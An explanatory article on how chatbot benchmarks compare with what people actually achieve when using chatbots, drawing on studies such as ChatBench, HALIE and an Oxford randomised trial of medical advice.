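# Evaluating chatbots together with the people who use them

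## What exactly is tested when a chatbot is evaluated?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are consumer products. Each is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of writing how to continue a text. People use chatbots to look things up, draft documents and get advice about health, law or money. Developers publish test scores for each new model, and buyers, journalists and governments use those scores to judge how well the product will work.

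Most chatbot scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. In these model-only tests, the evaluator gives the model a prepared question and marks the reply, and nobody who needs the answer takes part. Someone using a chatbot at home has to decide what to type and what to do with the reply, and the product sends the message to the model with its own settings. The user, prompt, model and interface form a joint system, whose results may differ from the model's score. Evidence is needed to establish how well one predicts the other, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what each kind of test measures.

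### One question, from need to decision

Suppose a 67-year-old woman has a headache and there is ibuprofen in her cupboard. She takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin, so paracetamol (acetaminophen) is the usual choice. She does not know this, and it does not occur to her that the warfarin matters. She is the user, and she brings her knowledge, habits and idea of what is worth mentioning to the conversation.

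A woman types "what can i take for a headache" into her phone. The prompt is that message and anything else she types later in the conversation. It should be considered separately from the user because she could have asked about the same headache in different words and received a different reply.

The interface here means everything the product puts between the user's message and the model: layout, hidden instructions, the choice of model, search, memory and follow-up questions. *System prompts*, a documentation page from Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes one part of it. Every conversation in the Claude apps starts with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the user does not write, which contains current information and directions about behaviour. For its current models, Anthropic publishes the version used in some of the chats with web search turned off, but not the versions used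 in other chats.

The interface also determines which model answers. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, free accounts get GPT-5.6 Luna by default, while eligible paying customers can select GPT-6. ChatGPT may switch to another model when a customer reaches a usage limit. Two people who type the same sentence into ChatGPT at the same time may therefore get answers from different models. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that users interact with a system and not with a raw model.

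The model now produces a reply from the woman's seven words, the hidden instructions, and anything the product has added from memory or search. Suppose the reply lists paracetamol and ibuprofen, and ends with a warning that people on blood thinners should avoid ibuprofen. The interface's layout then determines how much of the reply fits on a phone screen.

In the last step, she reads the first two lines, recognises ibuprofen and takes it. Every sentence of the reply is correct, but she still reaches the wrong result. If she had scrolled down, or if the chatbot had asked about her other medicines, she might have sent a second message and chosen differently. A conversation can repeat these steps many times, with each reply shaping the next prompt.

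### What a model-only test holds fixed

An evaluator testing the same medical knowledge might write: "A 67-year-old woman who takes warfarin has a tension headache. Which over-the-counter painkiller is most suitable?" Four options follow, lettered A to D.

The information is complete because the question was written by an expert who knows the answer, and therefore which details matter, and who included the age and the warfarin. The test format, meaning the evaluator's rules for the answer, allows only a single letter, so the model can't ask anything back. Software sends the question through an API, which gives it access to the model without the consumer product around it. Anthropic notes that updates to the system prompt in the Claude apps do not apply to the Claude API. A marking program then compares the letter with the key, and nobody takes any medicine based on the answer.

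*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) gives a more technical list of nine layers that can differ between a chat product and an API. They include how typed text is handled, how the account is routed, hidden instructions, settings for randomness and reasoning effort, search tools, and the final display. The provider chooses most of these in a chat product, while a developer using an API sets some and leaves others empty. In either case, outsiders cannot observe the hardware that runs the model or its exact version.

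Benchmarks differ in how much they hold constant. Some use questions collected from real users, and some accept free-text answers. *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (2024) distinguishes static from interactive evaluations by the role that people play. In a static evaluation, people may write the prompts or grade the replies. In an interactive one, they are the subjects of the study, and the evaluator examines either the conversation or the decision at the end of it. By this criterion, a benchmark of real user questions still tests only the model, because the people who asked never see the replies.

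Researchers have good reasons for holding so much fixed. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, point out that using the API lets researchers run larger experiments more cheaply, control the model's settings and avoid noise from the chat interface. If a model fails when given every relevant fact, the fault is its own, whereas a failure in ordinary conversation could have several causes. Model-only tests are also useful for finding out what a model can do at its best. Evaluators try to draw out that performance, for instance with better instructions or extra attempts, in a process called elicitation.

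Reading the score as a forecast of what will happen on the woman's phone is a problem because the API is not what chatbot users encounter, as Kirgis and colleagues also observe. Companies update many models without announcing it, so even a test of a model under a fixed name has "a moving target".

### Three scores

Suppose researchers turn the headache case into a study. They ask the model 100 prepared questions about warfarin, and it answers 95 correctly, so the model-only score is 95%. They then ask 100 people who take warfarin to use the chatbot to decide what to take for a headache, and 70 make a suitable choice. The joint score, which is how often people using the chatbot reach the right result, is 70%. Another 100 similar people decide without the chatbot, and 60 choose suitably, so the score for people on their own is 60%.

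The drop from 95 to 70 could happen like this. Of the 100 people with the chatbot, 60 mention warfarin. The model is right for 95% of them, so 57 receive a correct reply, and 50 of those act on it. The other 40 never mention warfarin, but 20 of them pick paracetamol anyway because it is what they have at home, which brings the number who choose correctly to 70.

All three numbers are correct, and they serve different purposes. A developer comparing two models would look at the model-only score of 95. A designer would look at the 25-point gap between that score and the joint score. A health service deciding whether to recommend the chatbot would care most about the 10-point advantage of people who used it over people who didn't.

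A better model may not help much in this example, because it improves the outcome only for users who mention warfarin. Raising the model-only score from 95% to 98% would add fewer than two people to the 70. An interface that got 20 of the 40 silent users to mention warfarin would add about seven, if they acted on correct replies as often as the others did. These numbers are invented, and with different ones the better model could help more than the better interface. A joint score can exceed the model-only score when users catch the model's mistakes. It can also fall below the score of people on their own when confident wrong replies lead them to abandon sound choices.

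### Reliability in use and repeat consistency

The joint score in such a study is an estimate of reliability in use, the probability that a stated group of users, with a stated interface, reaches an acceptable result. For a given task one can write it as

R(G, I) = P(acceptable result | user from group G, interface I).

The figure has no definite meaning unless G and I are specified. The 70% above applies to people on warfarin using one particular product, and it would be a poor guide to how well pharmacists would do with the same chatbot.

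Repeat consistency is a different quantity: how often the same input gets the same result when someone runs it again. Wang and colleagues measure it as test–retest agreement, the average probability that two runs on the same question are both right or both wrong. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each independent run, the agreement is

p² + (1 − p)².

For p = 0.9 this gives 0.82. The minimum is 0.5, at p = 0.5, and the value is 1 when the model is always right or always wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which covers models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, likewise defines "outcome consistency" as consistent success or consistent failure on repeated attempts at the same task.

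A system can therefore have either property without the other. Suppose a chatbot always answers "what can i take for a headache" by recommending ibuprofen and saying nothing else. Its repeat consistency is perfect, but its reliability in use is zero for people on warfarin who type those words and follow the advice.

Another chatbot might name a suitable painkiller in only half of its opening replies to the same message, which is the lowest possible agreement between runs. If its interface always then asked which other medicines the person takes, and 95 users in 100 settled on paracetamol after that exchange, its reliability in use would be high despite the erratic opening replies. If the evaluator scored whole conversations instead of opening replies, and each user had the same 95% chance of success, agreement would rise to about 0.9. Evaluators therefore need to state which result they compared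 when they report consistency. They also need to label the figure carefully, because many authors follow psychological testing and call agreement between runs "reliability".

### Ecological validity

Evaluators usually use the term "ecological validity" for how well behaviour in a test matches behaviour in ordinary use. The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced it in the 1940s to mean the correlation between a sensory cue and the object it signals. Its meaning has since widened, and critics complain that researchers now use it loosely, to approve of their own experiments or dismiss other people's. The term is more useful when evaluators specify in which respects a test is lifelike.

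Wang and colleagues, adapting a 2001 scheme by the psychologist Mark Schmuckler, distinguish three dimensions. Content is the model's input. In the headache case, the woman's seven words and the evaluator's clinical vignette differ in content. Task is what the model has to do with that input, and picking a letter from four is a different task from helping someone choose a medicine. Context is the technical and interactive environment. The woman uses a phone app with hidden instructions, while the evaluator uses a bare API.

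An evaluation can be realistic on one dimension and artificial on another. Chatbot Arena and WildBench make the content more realistic by drawing on users' open-ended requests. GDPval, a set of economically valuable work tasks, and τ-bench, which tests models that use tools while serving a user, make the task more realistic. Wang and colleagues argue that context has had comparatively little attention, and their audit sends identical questions to chat products and to the matching APIs. If volunteers used the real ChatGPT app to work through a written scenario, the context would be realistic but the content would be partly artificial, since volunteers tend to borrow the scenario's words.

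### Where the joint view comes from

Engineers and designers evaluated people and machines together long before language models existed. The International Organization for Standardization's standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018) defines usability by how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily particular users can reach particular goals in a particular context. Under this definition, usability is "not an attribute of a product", although a product's features can contribute to it. Reliability in use likewise depends on the users, their goals and the context as well as on the chatbot.

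Human factors engineering, the study of how people's abilities and limits affect their use of equipment, also explains how that use can fail. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) treats users, the environment of use and the user interface as one "device-user system". The user perceives information from the device, interprets it, decides and acts; the device responds, and the cycle starts again. The guidance classifies the outcome as either correct use or "use error", which is an action or omission that the manufacturer did not expect, that produces a result the user did not expect, that does or could cause harm, and that device failure alone does not explain.

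The woman who took ibuprofen after a correct reply comes close to this description. The classification does not blame her, since FDA wants manufacturers to design such errors out where they can. FDA also gives a practical reason for testing with people: many use errors cannot be foreseen until someone simulates and observes the device's use. The parallel is limited because FDA's "user interface" consists of what users see, hear and touch, plus labels and training, while a chatbot's interface includes instructions and model choices that users never see.

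In research on human–computer interaction, the gap between what users want and their knowledge of how to get a system to do it is called the "gulf of execution", a term that *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces to Donald Norman in 1988. Chatbot users face this gap when they turn a need into a prompt, but it is easy to overlook because typing a sentence seems to take no skill.

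*Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) made the clearest early call for this kind of testing in language technology. It describes an ideal procedure with four steps. First, researchers identify a group of people who would benefit from a language interface for some task. Second, they record members of that group using a simulated system, in which a human operator plays the machine. Third, they train a model on the recordings. Finally, people from the same group use the model and judge it.

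In their view, benchmarks of the time commonly departed from this ideal in five ways: artificial language, artificial tasks, participants who were not prospective users, scripts that gave participants words to use, and single-turn conversations. One of their examples is a set of questions about photographs that researchers built partly with blind people in mind. Sighted workers wrote the questions and were told to "stump" a smart robot.

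De Vries and colleagues wrote about systems with one definite purpose, such as booking a restaurant or querying a database, and left social chatbots aside. A general chatbot has no single population of users, so for their first step the evaluator has to choose one and state the choice. Their argument about conversation applies unchanged. Evaluators often give a system the correct transcript of a conversation up to some point and mark only its next reply, in effect assuming that the system made no earlier mistakes. In real use, a mistake leads the user to clarify or complain, and the conversation departs from the transcript. De Vries and colleagues conclude that only a test with people in the conversation can measure whether the system recovers.

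## Do model-only scores predict what people achieve with the model?

Even when model-only scores differ from joint scores, they may still predict which of two models will do better with users. To test how well benchmarks predict both the ranking of models and the joint score, researchers have given the same tasks to models alone and to people using them.

### HALIE and the first changes in ranking

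In 2022, Lee and colleagues introduced an early framework for evaluating people and language models together, called HALIE (Human-AI Language-based Interaction Evaluation). A standard benchmark scores the quality of a finished output from an outsider's point of view. With HALIE, evaluators can also study the process, for instance by counting the messages a user needed, ask the users themselves, and measure preferences such as enjoyment. These three two-way choices give eight kinds of measurement, of which a standard benchmark covers one.

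The researchers applied the framework to five tasks: talking about social situations, answering multiple-choice questions, solving crosswords, editing summaries and writing metaphors. Each participant worked with one of four models that predate ChatGPT. Three were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, and the fourth was Jumbo, from AI21 Labs.

In the question-answering task, 342 crowd workers answered half of a quiz with a model's help and half without. People did best with TextDavinci, a GPT-3 version trained to follow instructions. In two of the five subjects, however, the model-only scores predicted people's results poorly. TextBabbage, a smaller GPT-3 version, was the least accurate model alone on nutrition, yet its users tied for first place with users of TextDavinci. On US foreign policy, the original GPT-3 (Davinci) scored highest alone and Jumbo lowest, but people did better with Jumbo than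 with Davinci. Lee and colleagues note that such reversals were the minority. Each subject also had only six questions, so a few answers could have changed the order.

Rankings also depended on who was judging. Outside judges rated TextBabbage's summaries the most consistent and relevant, but users rewrote them more than any other model's. Crossword players found TextDavinci the most helpful model on all five puzzles, but it significantly raised the share of correct letters on only one, and its users did worse on another. Lee and colleagues suspect that users mistook fluent, confident errors for help. If so, user satisfaction cannot replace a measure of what people achieve with the model.

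### ChatBench: the same questions with and without users

The HALIE quiz drew on only 30 questions, too few to show how large the differences usually are. After removing questions that contained errors, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) used 396 in *ChatBench*. The questions came from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark spanning 57 subjects, and covered conceptual physics, moral reasoning and three levels of mathematics.

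Each participant answered three questions alone and then nine with an unnamed chatbot. The chatbot ran on either GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, or Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta. The researchers randomly assigned people to two conditions. In the answer-first condition, participants answered each of the nine questions before consulting the chatbot, so the researchers could see how it changed each person's answer. In the direct-to-AI condition, participants could use the chatbot immediately, which is probably closer to ordinary use.

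Participants earned $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer. They had to send the chatbot at least one message per question, and the web page stopped them from copying the question text. The researchers released 7,336 conversations, including some from two pilot studies, and also used them to train a simulated user. The main results come from a further 650 recruits.

For comparison, Chang and colleagues put every question to each model alone 50 times in each test format. In the letter-only format, they told the model to reply with a single letter. In the free-text format, they gave it the question and the four options with no further instruction, and GPT-4o extracted the final answer from its reply. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Its letter-only column uses the version with five worked examples before the question.

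| Subject and model | People alone | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | People with model, direct-to-AI | People with model, answer-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | | | | | |
| Elementary mathematics | 78 | 74 | 99 | 92 | 90 |
| High-school mathematics | 41 | 49 | 85 | 70 | 73 |
| College mathematics | 28 | 44 | 73 | 52 | 52 |
| Conceptual physics | 55 | 96 | 97 | 84 | 84 |
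| Moral scenarios | 73 | 80 | 72 | 79 | 78 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | | |
| Elementary mathematics | 81 | 43 | 88 | 86 | 90 |
| High-school mathematics | 45 | 30 | 64 | 62 | 64 |
| College mathematics | 40 | 30 | 41 | 46 | 48 |
| Conceptual physics | 46 | 57 | 62 | 67 | 73 |
| Moral scenarios | 79 | 31 | 49 | 72 | 74 |

Letter-only scores differed from the joint score by 21 percentage points on average, and free-text scores by 10. Letting the model answer in free text therefore removed about half of the error without involving users. The change mattered most for Llama, whose score in elementary mathematics rose from 43% to 88%, close to what its users achieved.

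The remaining error went in opposite directions for the two models. With the five subjects weighted equally, GPT-4o scored 85% alone in free text and about 75% with users, while Llama scored 61% alone and 67% or 70% with users, depending on the condition. The 25-point gap between the models shrank to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and to 5 when they answered on their own first. The model with the better benchmark score still did better overall with users, but the benchmark greatly overstated how much the choice of model would matter to them. A gap this small could matter to a company deciding whether to run a cheap model on its customers' phones.

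Model-only scores also predicted only weakly which questions people would get right with a chatbot. The correlation between a question's free-text score and its joint score was about 0.45, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none. The model's score had a weaker correlation, about 0.27, with how much a chatbot improved people's results on a question. Combining the model's score with the score of people working alone raised the correlation with the joint score to 0.55 in the answer-first condition and 0.63 in the direct-to-AI condition.

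### Why the scores diverge

A model-only test would imitate real use well if people typed the question roughly as written, received an answer and submitted it. Chang and colleagues used a GPT-4o program to classify the conversations, and it found that only 34% followed this pattern. In the rest, users sometimes improved the outcome and sometimes made it worse.

Users lowered accuracy mainly by leaving out information. In more than 300 conversations with GPT-4o, the user got a question wrong that the model had answered correctly in all 50 free-text attempts on its own. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%, so most of the errors did not come from users ignoring good advice. In 69% of the conversations, the user's first real message was not a close rewording of the question. Often it was a related but ambiguous question,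 such as a mathematics problem with a necessary detail missing.

Users working with a model also correctly answered some questions that the model alone got wrong in more than nine out of ten free-text attempts. In nearly half of these conversations, the model gave the right answer, which suggests that the user's way of asking had helped. In about a tenth, the model's answer improved during the conversation. In other cases, the model never gave the right answer, but the user chose correctly anyway. Users successfully overruled Llama much more often than GPT-4o, partly because Llama made more mistakes for them to catch.

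Scores differ less between models when people use them. This is largely because incomplete prompts can lower a strong model's score a lot and users' knowledge can add little to it, while users who know the subject can raise a weak model's score considerably. On the moral scenarios, the clearest case, Llama scored 49% alone, and people using it scored 72% to 74%. But people in the same group had scored 79% without any chatbot, so the high joint score reflects what they already knew and is no evidence that Llama helped.

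Overall, the chatbots helped. In the answer-first condition, people corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using the chatbot and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, someone who can answer 55 out of 100 questions alone would gain about 24 correct answers and lose five or six, for a total of roughly 74. Most of the gain seems to have come from people adopting the chatbot's answer. In one pilot, 63 of the 66 answers that changed from wrong to right matched the chatbot's.

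### How far the ChatBench result carries

Chance only partly explains why the correlation across questions was weak. On average, only about four people answered each question with a given model in a given condition, so one person's mistake could lower a question's joint score by 25 points. Chang and colleagues simulated users whose chance of answering each question correctly equalled the model's free-text score. With as many simulated answers as real ones, the correlation was between 0.88 and 0.94, so noise alone can't explain the 0.45 found with real users.

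The simulation can't show what a much larger study would find, because it assumes that joint scores vary as widely between questions as model-only scores do. If joint scores vary less, the same noise would weaken the measured correlation more. For example, if 60% of the variation in the measured joint scores were real and the rest were chance, a true correlation of 0.58 would appear as 0.45. The benchmark would then be a somewhat better guide than it looks, but still a poor one for individual questions.

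The use of exam questions is a more serious limitation, and it could bias the result either way. Participants had every relevant fact on the screen, whereas people with a problem of their own may not know which facts matter, like the woman who did not think to mention warfarin. A medical trial at Oxford studied that difficulty more directly. In this respect ChatBench probably makes the user's job too easy. But participants also had to retype long problems that they had not chosen and could not paste, and some of the missing details may be due to how tedious that was. Chang and colleagues defend the ban on copying on the grounds that a real question is usually in the user's head, but someone else's mathematics problem is not.

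The 10-cent bonus seems to have made little difference, raising accuracy by about 3 points in the pilots. But ten cents is a small stake, so this is weak evidence about how people behave when they are deciding on a treatment or signing a contract. The participants were all US-based workers on the recruitment site Prolific, and they used a plain chat page built for the study. A product that asked users for missing details might have produced a different joint score with the same models.

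The choice of model-only score can determine whether people appear to add anything. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed the ChatBench data for 667 people and concluded that people and models together achieve more than either does alone. They put GPT-4o's own accuracy at 71% and Llama's at 39%, and found that this 32-point gap shrank to about 6 points with users. The 71% and 39% match ChatBench's letter-only scores, where the model may reply only with a letter, when each question counts equally. By the same calculation, the free-text scores, where the model may write a normal reply, are 87% and 64%. People using GPT-4o score about 78%, which is above the model's letter-only score but well below its free-text score.

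Riedl and Weidmann also report that people improved on questions the model could not solve alone. If they identified those questions from the letter-only scores, the model may have been able to solve some of them in free text. Another result, which does not depend on this baseline, is that people's ability to answer questions alone correlated only moderately (0.34) with their ability to answer them with a chatbot. Knowing a group's score alone and the model's score alone is therefore not enough to predict their joint score.

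### Has the gap narrowed with newer models?

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024, and much stronger models have replaced them. None of the studies below repeated ChatBench's design or tested the GPT-6 generation, so they answer the question only indirectly. They do not show that the gap between model-only scores and people's results with the model has closed, and in some tasks it seems to grow as models improve.

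The closest comparison is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). In this study, people with little biology experience had free use of several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Access to the models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, after statistical adjustment, but the models often did better alone. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, the models averaged 0.61 out of 1, compared with 0.42 for the people using them.

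The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, on which the assisted novices scored 0.28 and the best model alone scored 0.21. Zhang and colleagues think this suggests that conversation helps with more open problems. The evidence is weak, because only ten people did the written tasks and a few participants found questions from this benchmark posted in full online. Participants could also search the web and compare several models, whereas each model tested alone answered from a single prompt.

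A laboratory trial also raises doubt about how well benchmark results carry over to novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found that access to models helped people get further through experimental procedures, even where it did not raise the number who finished. According to the paper, benchmarks may overstate how useful models are to untrained people, or the participants may not have known how to use the models well. More practice with chatbots would help in the second case.

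The strongest evidence that a better model need not improve people's results comes from professional work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and gave them one of 13 models or none. Experts graded their work out of 7. On writing and analysis tasks, participants averaged 3.5 without a model and 4.3 with one. The experts then graded work that the models produced alone. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about half a point to its grade, and the best models averaged more than 6.

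Unlike the models' own grades, the grades of people using the models stayed at about 4.35 whether the model was weak or strong. People improved on the drafts of weak models, which earned between 3.3 and 3.7 alone, but handed in worse work than the strongest models would have produced without them. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of about 0.3 points in people's grades for each tenfold increase in computing power. Even a rise of that size would be little more than half of the gain for the models alone.

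The payment rules may have contributed, since a grade of 5 earned the same bonus as a 7 and participants had no financial reason to aim higher. But the rules can't fully explain the result, because the average grade stayed below 5. Merali also found that each year of model progress cut the time people took by about 8%, a benefit that a quality score doesn't measure.

People working with a model sometimes do better than the model alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI models answered 81.7% of questions correctly. The people alone answered little more than a third correctly, and picking the team's best model for each question in hindsight would have given about three quarters. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) asked 112 people nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages. Participants used a chatbot that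 retrieved passages from the manual and ran on a small, medium or large Llama model. At every model size, they did better than the same system given only one attempt at the original question.

People in the flight-manual study could open the manual themselves, read the passages behind a reply and rephrase a question that had failed, none of which the model-only test included. People have less room to contribute when the model already has all the information and knows the subject better than they do. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested such a situation with GPT-5-mini, which outscored people by about 19 points on average. The researchers combined the model's answers with those of more than 420 participants in several ways, including showing people the model's two most likely answers. The best combination reached 69.3%, only 0.4 points above the model alone,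 and the study was too small to distinguish that from no gain. Seeing the two answers made people more accurate when the model was right but didn't meaningfully help them when it was wrong.

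## Where does correct information get lost between a person and a chatbot?

People who ask a chatbot about an illness must work out which symptoms to mention, describe them, make sense of the reply and decide whether to see a doctor. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomised trial at Oxford that tested much of this sequence. The researchers recorded the conversations and the final decisions, so it is possible to see roughly where correct answers were lost.

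### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill in everyday life, with causes ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). Each scenario included some irrelevant facts, so readers had to pick out the ones that mattered. The doctors revised the text until they all agreed on which of five courses of action was best: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

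The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chat page connected to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or a trusted website, most often the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, and the researchers stopped collecting responses when they had 600 from each group.

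Participants chose one of the five courses of action and named every medical condition they considered relevant to the choice. The second answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list. To test the models alone, the researchers gave each one the full scenario and the same questions, 60 times per scenario. They registered the plan for the human study in advance but added the model-only tests later to help explain its results.

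### From the model's knowledge to the person's answer

The table shows both outcomes as percentages of responses. Bean and colleagues report the users' results as upper limits that apply to all three models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naming a relevant condition** | | | |
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
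| User's final answer contains one | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |
| **Choosing the right course of action** | | | |
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| User's final answer | under 44.2 | under 44.2 | under 44.2 |

When tested without users, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but they mentioned one in only about 69% of conversations with users. Bean and colleagues infer that users did not give the models necessary information. That is probably the main reason, though the two figures also come from different tasks. In the model-only test, the researchers asked directly for all relevant conditions. A user might ask only how to relieve the pain, and a model could answer well without naming any illness.

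An expert quoted in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* said the comparison was "somewhat misleading" because people with experience of language models had probably written the queries for the models alone. The researchers actually used the scenario and the participants' own questions, with no special prompting. But the objection is partly right, because doctors had written the scenario, so the 94.9% figure describes models working from a doctor's account of the illness.

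More information was lost between the conversation and the final answer. Dividing 34.5 by 69 doesn't give the exact share of correct suggestions that users took up, because some users may have recognised the illness themselves and named it although the model never did. Suppose the model mentions a relevant condition in 69 of 100 conversations, and 34 final answers contain one. If all 34 came from those 69 conversations, 49% of the users who saw a relevant condition named one. If the other 31 users all named one unaided, only three of the 69 did, or 4%. The true rate could be anywhere between these limits, so in at least half of the conversations where the model mentioned a relevant condition, the user's answer did not include one.

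One difficulty was that the models mixed correct suggestions with incorrect ones. They offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Users named 1.33 conditions on average, and 38.7% of those were on the list. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been right 34% of the time, so users were hardly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

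The often-quoted fall from 94.9% to 34.5% applies only to naming a condition. On the second outcome, choosing what to do, the models alone were right in only 56.3% of cases on average, so users who followed their advice perfectly would still have been wrong more than four times in ten. About 43% of all the answers in the trial were right on this outcome, so the models' own errors accounted for more of the wrong answers than the conversation did.

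The models' scores on exam questions did not predict these results well. The researchers selected 236 questions on the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, and compared each model's score with its users' results on the matching scenario. The exam score was higher in 26 of 30 comparisons for the course of action and in all 30 for naming conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated, although some scenarios had very few matching questions (only six for tinnitus), which would weaken any correlation. Conversations with simulated patients did not predict the users' results well either.

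### What happened in the conversations

To find out why information went missing, the researchers read 30 of the 1,800 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and nine never did. In one conversation about gallstones, the user left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came, which could have pointed to the right diagnosis.

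These omissions resemble the ones in ChatBench. The Oxford participants also had the whole scenario to work from, but they didn't know which facts mattered, and people without medical training can hardly be expected to. Several narrowed the conversation further by asking closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which invite an answer about little besides stress.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the user gave more detail. In two others, a model focused its reply on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model recommended that a participant in the UK call an incomplete US phone number, and also recommended Australia's emergency line.

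In one example, two users described the subarachnoid haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar words. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but their notes on the transcripts show that only the user who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is a classic sign of this kind of bleed, so the other user had left out an important fact. GPT-4o still had enough information to recommend emergency care, because the symptoms that both users reported can also mean meningitis, which is an emergency too.

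It is hard to divide the failures neatly between people and models. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a hospital physician's commentary on the trial, lists incomplete messages and misread replies as human factors, and narrow or inconsistent replies as model factors. But a doctor who hears "I have a terrible headache" asks when it started. If a chatbot doesn't ask, the missing fact is as much the chatbot's failure as the user's. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important.

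Correct advice can also go unnoticed because of how a reply presents it. In one example from *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of chatbots' advice on when to seek care, the best next step for someone who felt dizzy was to answer a few questions, but the reply put them at the end of a long text, after other medical advice. In the Oxford trial, some participants judged replies by their tone. Two of them seem to have treated the model like a person, and one explained a decision by writing, "the AI seemed pretty confident".

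Some conversations went well. One participant guided Llama 3 back to the right diagnosis after it misinterpreted the symptoms of renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone. Another deliberately withheld information and later used it to check the model's suggestions.

Thirty transcripts are enough to identify kinds of failure but not to measure how common they are. The true share of partial first messages, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. The quality of a conversation is also hard to judge. For *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters assessed how well the models communicated in twelve of the trial's longest conversations. When a model failed to reply, one rater treated it as a technical fault and the other as "hostile" behaviour.

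### The comparison with people's usual sources

The control group was better at naming conditions than the users of any of the three models. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users as a whole. If a third of the chatbot users' answers included a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group's answers would have. The control group also named more of the serious "red flag" conditions. The paper's abstract describes the chatbot users as "no better than the control group" on both outcomes, which understates how much worse they did at naming conditions.

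The trial did not establish the cause of the difference. The control group may have benefited from NHS website pages on individual conditions, where readers can compare symptoms with a description and find the name of an illness. Poor marking is unlikely to be the cause, because when the researchers checked their matching software against 200 answers they had marked by hand, about 96% of the answers it accepted were correct.

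The chatbot users and the control group did about equally well at choosing what to do. All groups beat the 20% expected from random guessing, and all tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. With 600 answers per group, each comparison has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so a modest benefit or harm from the chatbots is still possible. Choosing the right action matters more for a patient's safety than naming the illness, because someone with meningitis who goes to the emergency department will get treatment whether or not they identified it.

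The trial's project page goes further than these results when it states that "people are better off using online searches or their own judgment". The researchers found no difference in the decision about care, and they had no group of people who relied on judgment alone.

Users' opinions were a poor guide to how much the chatbot had helped them. Participants who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes, although they had done worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing care. Crossword players in HALIE also rated a model as helpful when it barely improved their results.

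### Role-play, older models and later trials

Participants in the Oxford trial acted out medical scenarios. A man of 60 might have had to imagine being a student with a sudden headache, and he received £2.25 whatever he decided. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the urgency and stress of a real illness. Fear could make people describe their symptoms more carefully or less so. Real patients can also answer a chatbot's questions about how they feel, whereas participants had to invent anything the scenario didn't mention. The scenarios covered mostly common conditions, and people might need more help with rare ones.

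The models are now more than two years old. Bean and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on performance and expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks. They consider it unclear whether users would also do better or whether the gap between the models' scores and users' results would only widen.

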